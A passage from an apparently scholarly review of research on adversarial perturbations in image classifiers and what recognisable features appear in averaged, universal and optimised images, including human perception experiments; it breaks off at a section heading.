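Menn and colleagues use the term "masking effect" for the pattern in the untargeted averages. Suppose a network relies on a pale fin against dark water. Darkening the fin and brightening the water lowers the score for "shark", so the perturbation looks like a faint photographic negative of the fin. The researchers therefore multiplied the pictures by −1 before showing them to anyone. In one example, a network was 87.5% confident that a photograph showed a tree frog. After they subtracted the frog-shaped pattern, it was 81.0% confident that the photograph showed an African chameleon.

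An ear that appears in an average of small perturbations over many models is the animal's own ear with its contrast reversed, not a new part. Its presence suggests that many networks respond to the contrast around the ear.

In targeted attacks, the perturbation added features of the new class, which Menn and colleagues call the generation effect. When the target for a hen was "cock", the crest became larger and redder, a green patch appeared below the head and the feathers grew brighter. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", the fur and blue eyes turned orange and the stripes became more pronounced. For display, the researchers scaled up the perturbations until the largest change was half the pixel range, so the colours in the pictures are much stronger than those the networks received.

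A crest is a nameable part, and it grew in the right place. But the hen already had a small one, and the evidence is two displayed examples without a human test. Menn and colleagues also deliberately chose pairs of similar classes, because averaging works badly for dissimilar ones. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of turning a car into a plane, which can be done in many ways. If one network puts a wing to the left of the car and another puts it above the roof, each wing fades in the average. The average can therefore lack a wing even if every individual perturbation contains one. The method can detect new parts only where the networks agree on their position, which is most likely when the old and new classes have nearly the same body.

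Untargeted attacks produced new shapes in the MNIST experiment, which used 100 networks of the same design with different starting weights. The averaged perturbation for a handwritten 1 contained a blurred 4 under one attack and a clear 7 under another. Single perturbations on MNIST already had recognisable features, so averaging makes less difference for simple images.

### The object region and the background

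Menn and colleagues tested whether the recognisable pattern affects the network by splitting each averaged perturbation along the object's outline, which they took from existing pixel-level annotations. They kept either the object region or the background, set each value in that region to +0.02 or −0.02 according to its sign, and added the result to the photograph. The table gives the mean accuracy of the test networks, with ranges covering the three gradient-based attacks.

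| Added to the photograph | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.8% |
| Random values of ±0.02 everywhere | 82.0% |
| Averaged perturbation, background only | 60.6–69.0% |
| Averaged perturbation, object region only | 32.2–37.0% |
| Averaged perturbation, whole image | 13–20% |

Perturbing the object region lowered accuracy far more than perturbing the background, even though the object region covered only about 45% of the image. In the version of the experiment without added noise, Menn and colleagues raised the size of the changes to 0.1, or about 26 levels. Accuracy then fell as low as 11.3% with the object region perturbed, but levelled off between 61.4% and 66.9% with the background perturbed.

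The perturbation evidently works mainly through the object, but it is less clear whether it works through the object's shape. Human-identifiable features are hard to define precisely, so Menn and colleagues counted everything inside the object's outline as human-identifiable, including texture and leftover speckle. The random values in the second row show that an arbitrary disturbance is not enough. A closer control would be to cut the object region of the perturbation into small tiles and shuffle them, which would keep most of the texture but destroy the fin.

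Their claims became more careful between the two versions. The 2022 version called human-recognisable information "the key conspirator" behind the wrong answers, while the 2023 version says the findings "do not rule out other factors".

### One network and many photographs

The other way to combine perturbations is to keep a single network and vary the photographs. A universal perturbation is one δ that changes the network's answer on most images. To compute a targeted one, an attacker looks for the δ within the budget that minimises

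E[L(x + δ, t)],

the average loss for the target class t over many photographs x. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so every step already combines many photographs, and whatever is peculiar to one of them tends to cancel.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, argue that a perturbation computed for a single image mostly reflects that image and hardly indicates the general character of the classifier. They therefore looked for one perturbation that would make VGG-16, a standard network, give the same target label to 256 random ImageNet photographs, none of them from the target class. One of the photographs, the seed, had a special role. The first stage of their method accumulates the perturbation:

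1. Apply the current perturbation to the seed and 31 other photographs.
2. Compute the gradient towards the target label for each, and combine the gradients so that the seed counts as much as the other 31 together.
3. Smooth the result with running averages from earlier rounds, then try a step in this direction and in the opposite one, and keep whichever gives the higher average probability of the target.
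4. Shrink the perturbation back to an ℓ2 norm of 10 if it has grown beyond that, and repeat until the average probability of the target reaches 0.8.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the clipping step implies, a perturbation with a norm of 10 spread evenly over a 224×224×3 image changes each value by between 6 and 7 levels on the 0–255 scale.

The second stage refined the pattern with a mask. Jalwana and colleagues fed the perturbation to the network's convolutional layers, which turn an image into a stack of coarse maps. They averaged these into one map of where the network responded most and used an automatic threshold to divide it into strong and weak regions. They multiplied the perturbation by 5 in the strong regions and by 0 in the weak ones, then returned to the first stage. They repeated the masking every 50 rounds, up to 300 rounds.

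Jalwana and colleagues found clear shapes in the results for classes such as "nail" and "centipede", and judged that people could associate these shapes with the target label. Different seeds gave different shapes for the same class. Three other standard networks also produced recognisable patterns. When the researchers pasted a uniform 64×64 patch into the same place in all the photographs, the pattern formed on or near the patch, presumably because the photographs were now identical there.

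The researchers stress that the method assumes "no external priors", meaning no outside knowledge of what a nail looks like. This is right in a narrow sense, because the method uses no pictures of the target class, no image generator and no penalty that favours smooth shapes, and the mask comes from the network under study. The mask also cannot create a nail shape, and shapes were already emerging before the first masking. But it deletes the scattered part of the perturbation and amplifies the compact part, which makes the picture easier to read. The researchers also chose the probability threshold of 0.8 for visual clarity. The pictures are best seen as a selection of the most legible patterns that still fool VGG-16. Nobody tested them on people who did not know the labels.

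*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) extended the method by computing one perturbation for a whole source class, such as all ostriches, and in one variant removing the limit on its size. On VGG-16, the salient features of the target class then appeared repeatedly across the perturbation. Even without a limit, such perturbations need not be huge, because the search stops once the label has changed for enough images. In a related experiment on MobileNet-V2, the average ℓ2 norms correspond to 9 to 19 levels per value if the change is spread evenly.

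Akhtar and colleagues found that the target's features became more pronounced when the source and target classes looked less alike. This seems to contradict Menn and colleagues, who avoided dissimilar pairs because the features cancelled. The results probably differ because Menn and colleagues averaged finished perturbations from 270 networks, which already had the wing in different places. Akhtar and colleagues ran a single search on one network, so a feature that appeared in one place early could be strengthened there. The perturbation also has to add more of the target's features when the classes are dissimilar, since an ostrich looks less like a zebra than a horse does.

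Akhtar and colleagues used adversarially trained networks for the harder tasks of generating and repairing pictures. They acknowledge that these networks encode an object's overall structure more clearly, and that standard networks would need a more sophisticated external mechanism for such tasks. Their results from standard networks are better described as recognisable local shapes than as complete, well-formed objects.

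### Heads, outlines and edges in universal perturbations

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) best isolates the effect of sharing one perturbation across many images. It compared single-image and universal perturbations on standard ResNet-18 networks trained on ten broad ImageNet classes, using targeted PGD with the same ℓ2 budget for both and no mask or seed. The only difference was whether each photograph had its own perturbation or many shared one. When magnified, the single-image perturbations were unidentifiable, while the universal ones contained patterns resembling dog and cat heads, birds, an insect, mushrooms and the outlines of cars and trucks.

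Park and colleagues then cut 64 random patches of 80×80 pixels out of each universal perturbation, scaled them to equal strength where their strengths differed much, and measured how often each patch alone moved test images to the target class. The most effective patches also looked most like the target. This test goes further than the contour test because it compares regions within the perturbation instead of treating the whole object as one block. However, the researchers judged the resemblance themselves, and they did not separate smaller parts, such as an ear, from the rest of the head.

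Single-image perturbations fell to the 10% success rate expected by chance when shifted by more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept some of their effect. This may be because universal perturbations contain object parts, such as a bird's head, which remain recognizable after a small shift.

Universal perturbations look similar in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scene with a class such as road, building or person. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) computed a single perturbation that made a network output the same target label map for any street photograph. With changes of up to 20 levels, the network gave 96.3% of the pixels in unseen photographs their target label. The local structure of the perturbation resembled the target scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges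 where the map called for buildings and fences. The task favours readable patterns because the target map puts each fence in the same place for every photograph, so the patterns don't cancel through misalignment.

*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) reports that untargeted universal perturbations differed between loss functions, but that the same loss function gave very similar patterns on two different image collections. The middle of these patterns had a uniform texture, and most of the object-like texture lay near the border. A shape in a universal perturbation may therefore depend on the loss function as well as the network.

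### Shared patterns and the individual network

Averaging keeps what many networks or many images have in common, which may not be what changed one network's answer on one image. Menn and colleagues computed their single-network perturbations on ResNet-50, which was also a test network. At a size of 0.02, these noise-like perturbations reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 83.0% to zero, but left the other three test networks at 63.3% on average. The averaged perturbations reduced ResNet-50 to 13.0% and the other three to 13.2%. The recognisable pattern is thus enough to cause most of the errors, but the single-network perturbations are slightly better at fooling ResNet-50, so some of their effect must come from something other than that pattern. Removing the part of each single-network perturbation that lies along the average and testing the remainder would show how much of the effect this is.

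A perturbation can succeed with almost no content shared across models. Crawford and colleagues changed the attack so that it misled one CIFAR-10 network without changing the predictions of identically trained copies. At 16/255, it still reached the target class 98.1% of the time. However, 85.7% of the images returned to their correct label after the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, whereas images from an ordinary PGD attack kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Their count of adversarial bugs suggests that ordinary attacks rarely succeed without shared features once the budget reaches 8/255, even though it is possible for them to do so.

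The features people can see in a perturbation are not necessarily the most useful for classification, and networks can share features that people cannot see. Park and colleagues trained new networks on perturbed photographs labelled with the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested the networks on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on single-image perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, while those trained on universal ones reached only 23.2%. Accuracy fell as more photographs shared each perturbation, to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Part of this drop may be due to memorisation, since a network that repeatedly sees the same few patterns can memorise them and learn little else. Memorisation would not explain why the universal perturbations were also less effective on other networks. Metzen and colleagues had found something similar in segmentation. Their perturbation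 made a second network label a street scene incorrectly, but the output hardly overlapped with the target map either. People could make out buildings and fences in the perturbation, but the second network did not label them as such.

Robust classifiers also have their own peculiarities. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes images optimised to bring out disagreements between a robust classifier and people. The targeted classifiers agreed with people at close to chance level, while networks the images did not target agreed with people more often. A substantial part of the disagreement was therefore specific to the targeted classifier, and averaging over networks would have removed it.

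Nobody seems to have directly repeated the human test by Menn and colleagues. The closest recent work, *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), combined both kinds of averaging by optimising a universal perturbation over many photographs and up to 64 CLIP encoders, which are networks trained to match pictures with captions. At a budget of 12/255, even the untargeted perturbations contained discernible objects or textures, but what people saw in them differed from what the networks recognised.

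## Images optimised with no size limit

Standard networks still produce mostly static when an image is optimised from random noise with no size limit, so a tight limit cannot be the reason for that static. Recognisable parts tend to appear once researchers add some other constraint, such as smoothness. An ear in such an image cannot be left over from a photograph of an animal, because the optimisation started from noise, but it is hard to tell how much of the ear comes from the network and how much from the constraint.

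### Fooling images

A fooling image means nothing to people, but a network labels it with near certainty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced thousands of them with an evolutionary algorithm, without using gradients. Their program kept the best image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In every round it picked one of these images at random, mutated a copy and ran the copy through AlexNet, a standard network. The copy replaced the best image of any class for which AlexNet gave it a higher probability.

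The program could store an image in two ways. The direct encoding listed every pixel value, and these values started as random noise and mutated independently. The indirect encoding stored a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a single mutation can change the whole picture. Because the network's units compute functions such as sines and Gaussians, the pictures tend to be symmetrical or repetitive.

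Directly encoded images looked like static. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in them over all classes was 21.6%, although its confidence reached at least 99% for 45 classes. With the indirect encoding, the median was 88.1% after only 5,000 generations, slightly above AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly.

The indirectly encoded images often contained features specific to their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "remote control" had a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" combined the orange of the animal with the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues thought that people would not guess the labels but would often see the connection once they knew them. Later experiments tested whether people could guess the labels. Stitches and buttons are nameable parts, so parts can raise a standard network's score even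 when the image doesn't start from a photograph. The encoding makes grids easy to draw, but the evolutionary algorithm kept this one because it raised the score for "remote control".

Many of the images repeated the same piece over and over. To test whether the repetition mattered, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images, the network's confidence fell only slightly. They concluded that the network had learned small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects, since otherwise endless rows of buttons should have made it less confident that an image showed a remote control. This may also help explain adversarial patches, which are small regions that an attacker can fill with any pattern to change the label of a whole scene.

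Evolution did worst on dogs and cats, the classes where one would look for ears and tails. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may be harder to fool about dogs and cats because ImageNet contains so many photographs of them. Alternatively, a pattern that fits one breed of spaniel may also fit others, and because the probabilities must add up to one, no single breed scores highly. If the second explanation is right, adding an ear would help little, because every spaniel has ears and they hardly distinguish one breed from another.

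The pieces were only partly specific to one network. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the images through a second network that differed only in its random starting weights, it gave 64% of them the same label as the first. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was about 20%.

They also tried following the gradient from a nearly uniform image. This reached 99.99% confidence, but most of the results were unrecognisable. When they shrank the pixel values slightly at each step, the images became more recognisable and the average confidence fell to 98.6%. With blurring and smaller gradient steps, some of the pictures were clearer still, although many classes never reached 99%.

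### Why standard networks need smoothing and random shifts

Feature visualisation uses the same kind of search to study a network, optimising an image to strongly activate a chosen unit or class. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that without constraints the result is full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit normally detects also appears, but the noise dominates.

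The source of the noise is not fully understood, but the network's design is thought to be partly responsible. Many layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones to make their maps smaller. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, some pixels receive larger gradients than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. This pattern grows stronger as the image is optimised over thousands of steps.

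Olah and colleagues arrange the remedies on a scale. An unconstrained search at one end gives adversarial examples, and picking real photographs from the dataset at the other end gives perfect realism. Three kinds of constraint lie between them:

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They remove noise, but also weaken real edges.
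- Random transformations shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each gradient step. A speckle that works only in one exact position then stops helping, while an eye still looks like an eye after a small shift.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a generative model considers likely. They give the most realistic pictures, but the generator may have supplied the realism.

Most of the article's own pictures combine preconditioning with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and resizing of up to 5%. Preconditioning represents the image as a sum of waves and rescales them so that the search changes broad, smooth patterns faster than fine ones. This affects how the search moves from one image to the next, but it doesn't rule out any image or change which one is best. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning merely speeds the search up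 or leads it to a different kind of image.

The resulting pictures do show eyes, snouts and fur, but a visible part may not be what the unit responds to. Optimising an image for one unit in the middle of GoogLeNet produced two eyes under downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The photographs that activated the unit most included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The unit mostly responded to fur, and the eyes in the first picture were incidental. However, the extra term can itself introduce unrelated eyes.

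The choice of which run to publish also matters. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts human brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the clearest face, with an eye, brow, nose and mouth, did not come from the run with the highest predicted activity. The paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection. This is reasonable for illustration, but it means the clarity of a published face depends partly on who chose it.

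### Does the part come from the network or the constraint?

A learned prior can produce a snout by itself, as Zaher and colleagues showed with StyleGAN counterfactuals. Blurring and random shifts contain no information about animals, so they cannot produce one by themselves, but they could make a vague pattern look more like a snout.

Frequency constraints allow a more exact answer. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural photographs and optimises only the phases. Oppenheim and Lim showed in 1981 that people can still recognise photographs rebuilt from their phases alone. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, found something similar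 inside three image classifiers. When he combined the phases (or their counterpart, the signs) of one image with the magnitudes of another at a hidden layer, the prediction followed the first image.

Fixing the magnitudes therefore gives a picture a natural mix of coarse and fine detail, but does little to determine which object it shows. If a snout appears, its shape comes from the phases, which the search set by following the network's gradient. However, Fel points out that a picture may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal what a network uses, including misleading cues it has picked up, so the constraint can hide this information.

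Adversarially trained networks don't need such help. When Engstrom and colleagues maximised single components of a robust network's representation, the same recognisable pattern appeared whether they started from noise or from photographs. The test photographs that activated a component most strongly usually showed its pattern too, which is a useful check because those photographs had not been optimised. In standard networks, components of the same layer remained hard to interpret even with random shifts and rotations. Engstrom and colleagues argue that constraints make it hard to separate the model's contribution from the prior's, and they see the lack of constraints as the main advantage of their images.

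But adversarial training is also a constraint, applied to the network's weights instead of the image. The patterns from a robust network belong to that network and are not evidence that a standard network has the same patterns hidden under its noise.

### Optimising at every resolution at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, make the strongest case that standard networks do contain such patterns. They optimised images to match a caption according to CLIP, with no image generator and no adversarial training. Their main change was to the way the search stores the image, which is

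I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)).

Each Pᵣ is an image of r×r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The method enlarges them all to full size and adds them up, and the tanh function keeps the result within the valid range of pixel values. Each gradient step adjusts all the resolutions at once.

Storing the image this way excludes almost nothing, because the largest component could represent practically any image by itself. Like preconditioning, it changes which patterns grow fastest. In a 7×7 component, each cell covers 32×32 = 1,024 pixels of the final image, and its slope is roughly the sum of the slopes for those pixels. That sum is about 1,024 times a typical slope if the slopes all have the same sign, but only about √1,024 = 32 times if they are random, because they largely cancel. Broad patterns therefore grow much faster than static. This probably explains much of why the method works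 so well, though Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory.

The other ingredients also matter. At each of 100 steps, the method averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels, and over three CLIP models. Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search:

1. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise.
2. Adding the altered copies and the extra models gave some structure, but not a coherent picture.
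3. Adding the multiple resolutions gave a natural-looking image.

They judged this comparison by eye, but they did measure the power spectrum, which shows how much of an image's variation occurs at each scale. In the generated images it fell roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency, as it does in natural photographs. The balance of coarse and fine detail is therefore natural, but random cloud-like patterns can have the same spectrum, so a match is not evidence that the objects are correct.

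The captions also affected how the pictures looked. To improve them, Fort and Whitaker added phrases such as "volumetric lighting" with a positive weight and "multiple exposure" with a negative one. They also discouraged text, because CLIP otherwise tended to give high scores to images that spelled out the caption. The published pictures therefore deliberately leave out written words, although these can raise CLIP's score.

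Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks trained only to recognise images contain a lot of knowledge about how to generate them. Volcanoes with plumes and flags with the right emblems are good evidence for this, since the resolutions and random shifts contain no information about either. But CLIP learned from captions that describe whole scenes, and a network trained on 1,000 labels may contain less information about how the parts of a scene fit together. Some CLIP models also worked badly for no obvious reason.

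### How far to trust an optimised picture

Even if a snout in an optimised picture does come from the network, the network might not use snouts to recognise dogs in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be unrelated to what a unit responds to in photographs. They added a small circuit to a standard network, Inception-V1, that could tell photographs from optimised images 99.5% of the time. A unit for feathers still worked as before on photographs, but when the input was an optimised image, the circuit switched to a different unit, so the visualisation showed something else, such as a doughnut. With a further change, it showed the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet only fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

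Such a circuit has to be built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unmodified network. They made visualisations for its classes and compared the activity these caused in each layer with the activity caused by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0. In those layers, the activity caused by an image optimised for a cat class resembled the activity caused by a cat photograph about as little as the activity caused by a pizza photograph did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

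This is a serious problem for inferring from the picture what evidence the network normally uses. But the measure compares whole layers, and optimised images often contain several snouts, odd colours and no body. A unit that responds to snouts could be active for both an optimised image and a photo of a real dog, even if most of the layer's activations differ. Comparing only the units that contribute most to the class score would be a fairer test for object parts.

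Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit. Suppose someone knows nothing about a network except which images give a unit its highest and lowest activation, and what those activations are. No method is then guaranteed to predict the unit's activation on a new image better than always guessing the midpoint. It may not even be possible to tell whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst case, and trained networks may be more predictable, but the layer comparison gives little reason to assume so. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining them with real photographs. Fel cites research in which such photographs helped people understand a network more than the visualisations did.

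### Sampling everything a network would call a cat

Feature visualisation looks for one very strong example. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead studied the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the perceptual manifold of the class and define it as all images x with p(c | x) > 0.9, where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. They sampled it as follows:

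1. Draw an image of uniform random noise.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the log probability of the class.
3. Clip all pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and stop at the first image with a probability above 0.9.

This search has no blurring, random shifts or natural-image prior, although some networks needed added noise, momentum or a different optimiser to reach the threshold. Salvatore and colleagues collected up to a million images per class and measured how many dimensions they spread over, using the participation ratio

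PR = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

Each λⱼ is the variance of the images along one principal direction of their covariance matrix. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, PR is k. If one direction has variance 9 and nine others have variance 1, PR is 18²/90 = 3.6 rather than 10, because half of the variance lies along a single direction.

For CIFAR-10 images, PR can be at most 3,072. It was about 3,060 in every class for the standard network, about 250 on average for the most robust networks, and about 10 for natural photographs of a class. A second measure, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the standard network, about 150 for the most robust ones and about 20 for photographs. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension,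 Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment".

These figures describe how the sampled images spread out, which is not quite the same as the dimension of the set. If the network's output changes continuously with the image, every image above the threshold is surrounded by a small region of images that are also above it, so the set strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, even for a robust network. The figures also depend on the starting points. A million images of pure noise would have a PR of about 3,063, because a finite sample slightly understates the full value. The standard network's PR of 3,060 is almost the same, which suggests that the search hardly changed the noise before the network became confident. This supports a simpler form of the main claim, that a tiny change to nearly any noise image is enough for a standard network to classify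 it as a "cat".

Most of the variance in natural photographs lies in broad patterns of light and colour, and an ear adds little to it, so a PR of 10 does not mean that ten numbers are enough to describe a dog. Smooth random patterns would also have a low PR. Salvatore and colleagues found that the spectrum of the samples was flat for standard networks, like that of white noise, and fell for robust ones, though less steeply than for photographs. Part of the drop from 3,060 to 250 therefore reflects smoother images. The directions of greatest variation in the robust networks' samples were barely closer to those of real photographs than random directions would be.

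An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found what looks like the opposite trend. Fort and colleagues searched for images of a class within random flat slices of image space and recorded how many dimensions a slice needed before the search usually succeeded. A class has a higher dimension if the slices need fewer. All CIFAR-10 classes had dimensions above 3,000, and the dimensions were higher for networks that were more robust to noise and other common corruptions. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things and consider different kinds of robustness, but a high dimension is evidently not a defect in every respect. Fort and colleagues also found that averaging the predictions of several networks lowered the dimension. Images that many networks confidently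 assign to the same class are rarer, which fits the clearer patterns that Menn and colleagues obtained by averaging.

### The distance from noise to a class

Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to explain why a high-dimensional set should be close to every image. They replace the set with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to its surface is approximately

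(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The coordinates of the random image and the ellipsoid's centre are both uniform between 0 and 1, so their squared difference averages 1/6 per coordinate, and no choice of point in the ellipsoid can reduce it in these directions. The second term comes from the other d directions, where the typical distance to the centre is √(d/6) and the ellipsoid covers R of it. With D = 3,072, the first term is 510 for d = 10 but only 2 for d = 3,060. In the researchers' simulation, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

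The model predicts the right direction but the wrong scale. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a squared length of only 3, so a squared distance of 50 would be far too large for an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10. In real networks, the measured squared distance from noise to the class covered a wider range, from close to zero for standard networks to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets. If the change is spread evenly, 600 corresponds to about 113 levels per value, so the search must alter the noise drastically before a robust network becomes confident. Starting from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances and much the same ranking of networks.

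The fixed threshold may exaggerate the contrast. Standard networks often assign a probability of 0.95 or more to ordinary test photographs, while robust ones typically assign 0.6 to 0.7 to those they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore higher than the probability a robust network usually assigns to a photograph of a real horse, so the search has to go further to reach it. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would show how much the fixed threshold affects the contrast.

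### Recognisable horses, dogs and deer

Most of the sampled images looked like noise, even for fairly robust networks. The table lists the CIFAR-10 examples for which Salvatore and colleagues give both a participation ratio and a description. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under strong attacks at 8/255.

| Robust accuracy | Class | Participation ratio | Appearance, judged by the researchers |
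|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | all ten | about 3,060 | noise |
| 43.2% | frog | 3,016 | unrecognisable |
| 43.2% | dog | 1,397 | unrecognisable |
| 60.0% | dog | 307 | recognisable |
| 60.0% | horse | 289 | recognisable |
| 71.1% | horse | 140 | recognisable |
| 71.1% | dog | 133 | recognisable |
| 71.1% | deer | 80 | recognisable |

The participation ratios and robust accuracies are measurements, but the last column is the impression of researchers who knew the class of every image. They show samples from all 18 networks and all ten classes, so they did not pick only the networks that suited them. But they did not count how many samples were recognisable or ask anyone else to judge them.

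The horses are still remarkable. The search began with noise and nothing in it favoured natural images, so their resemblance to horses comes from the network's gradient. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that the low dimension is the cause, but this is less clear. Adversarial training could produce both the low dimension and the recognisable shapes, and none of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension. Training a network to do that without adversarial examples, and looking at its samples, would help to separate the effect of low dimension from that of adversarial training.

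They repeated the study on nine ImageNet classes with a threshold of 0.8. The participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for photographs. It again fell as robust accuracy rose. Samples from the standard network looked like noise, while those from the most robust networks began to show textures, areas of consistent colour and recognisable "object sub-parts". This is one of the few explicit reports of parts in images grown from noise without a visual prior, but it too relies on visual inspection, and they do not say which parts they saw.

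Salvatore and colleagues also sampled CLIP, so their results can be compared with those of Direct Ascent Synthesis. They used one of the same types of CLIP model and also tried to match a caption, but they optimised the pixels directly. Real photographs typically reach a similarity of about 0.3 to a simple caption. Salvatore and colleagues found images with a similarity of 0.6, all of which looked like noise. The set of images matching "a photo of a bedroom" was as high-dimensional as the set matching a string of random letters.

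CLIP therefore gives high scores both to static and to Fort and Whitaker's volcanoes. The search method determines which of the two a researcher sees, and static is much easier to find because there is so much more of it. But the multiple resolutions and random shifts contain no information about volcanoes, so the volcano's shape has to come from CLIP. Likewise, when blurring and random shifts make a snout visible in an image optimised for a standard classifier, the snout's shape has to come from the classifier.

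## What people recognise in perturbed images

Several research groups have shown perturbed images to people who had no part in making them. In nearly all of these experiments, participants picked an answer from a list, and both the length of the list and the wrong answers on it affect the result. The list also gives participants a hint they would not have if they described the image in their own words.

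### Cats and dogs shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on networks also influence people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten standard networks at once, because a pattern that fools many networks is more likely to fool another, and perhaps a person. They also put a simulated retina in front of every network. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so this layer, based on measurements from macaques, blurred the image more towards the edges. Without it, a perturbation could have depended on fine detail that the eye can't resolve.

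The 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random high-contrast patterns, and participants pressed one of two buttons. Each session used one pair of classes, either cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. People make mistakes at this speed even on clean photographs, so a weak influence can show up in their error rate.

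Some photographs were clean, and some had a perturbation towards the other class of the pair, with an ℓ∞ norm of 32 levels out of 255. Others, used as a control, had such a perturbation turned upside down, which adds just as much noise but means the patterns no longer line up with the object. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two held-out networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones usually fooled them.

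People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66, which is usually considered a medium effect. In the cat and dog sessions, only 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright perturbations.

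A perturbation could cause mistakes just by hiding whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog, such as the muzzle. Turning the perturbation upside down doesn't rule this out, because the flipped version may no longer cover the muzzle. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a condition in which both answers were wrong. They perturbed photographs of something else, such as an aeroplane, by 40 levels towards one of the two classes. Hiding parts of an aeroplane favours neither "cat" nor "dog", yet people chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, and it was clear in quick answers but not in slow ones.

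This is good evidence that the perturbations bias people's choice between two options, but not that people recognise objects in them. Participants shown an aeroplane only chose "dog" as the better of two wrong answers, and a vaguely dog-like texture could be enough for that. The weaker effect of the upside-down perturbations suggests that much of the influence comes from altering edges already in the photograph, not from drawing separate shapes. But this control is inconclusive, because an upside-down dog's face would also be hard to recognise in 63 milliseconds.

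Elsayed and colleagues illustrated the effect of the budget and the number of networks with one photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. They perturbed it towards "dog" with budgets from 8 to 40 levels and with one to ten networks. Even the 8-level perturbation made the cat look more like a dog to them, and the resemblance was markedly weaker when they used fewer networks or removed the simulated retina. They did not use this photograph in the experiment, and they did not measure how people's answers changed with the budget or the number of networks.

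Veerabadran and colleagues also tested the cat and dog images without a time limit, on 50 people recruited online. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with upside-down ones. People could still usually recognise the original animal, but some of the difference between upright and upside-down perturbations remained. The researchers accept that part of the original effect could come from the perturbations hiding detail in the images.

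### Choosing between two versions of a photograph

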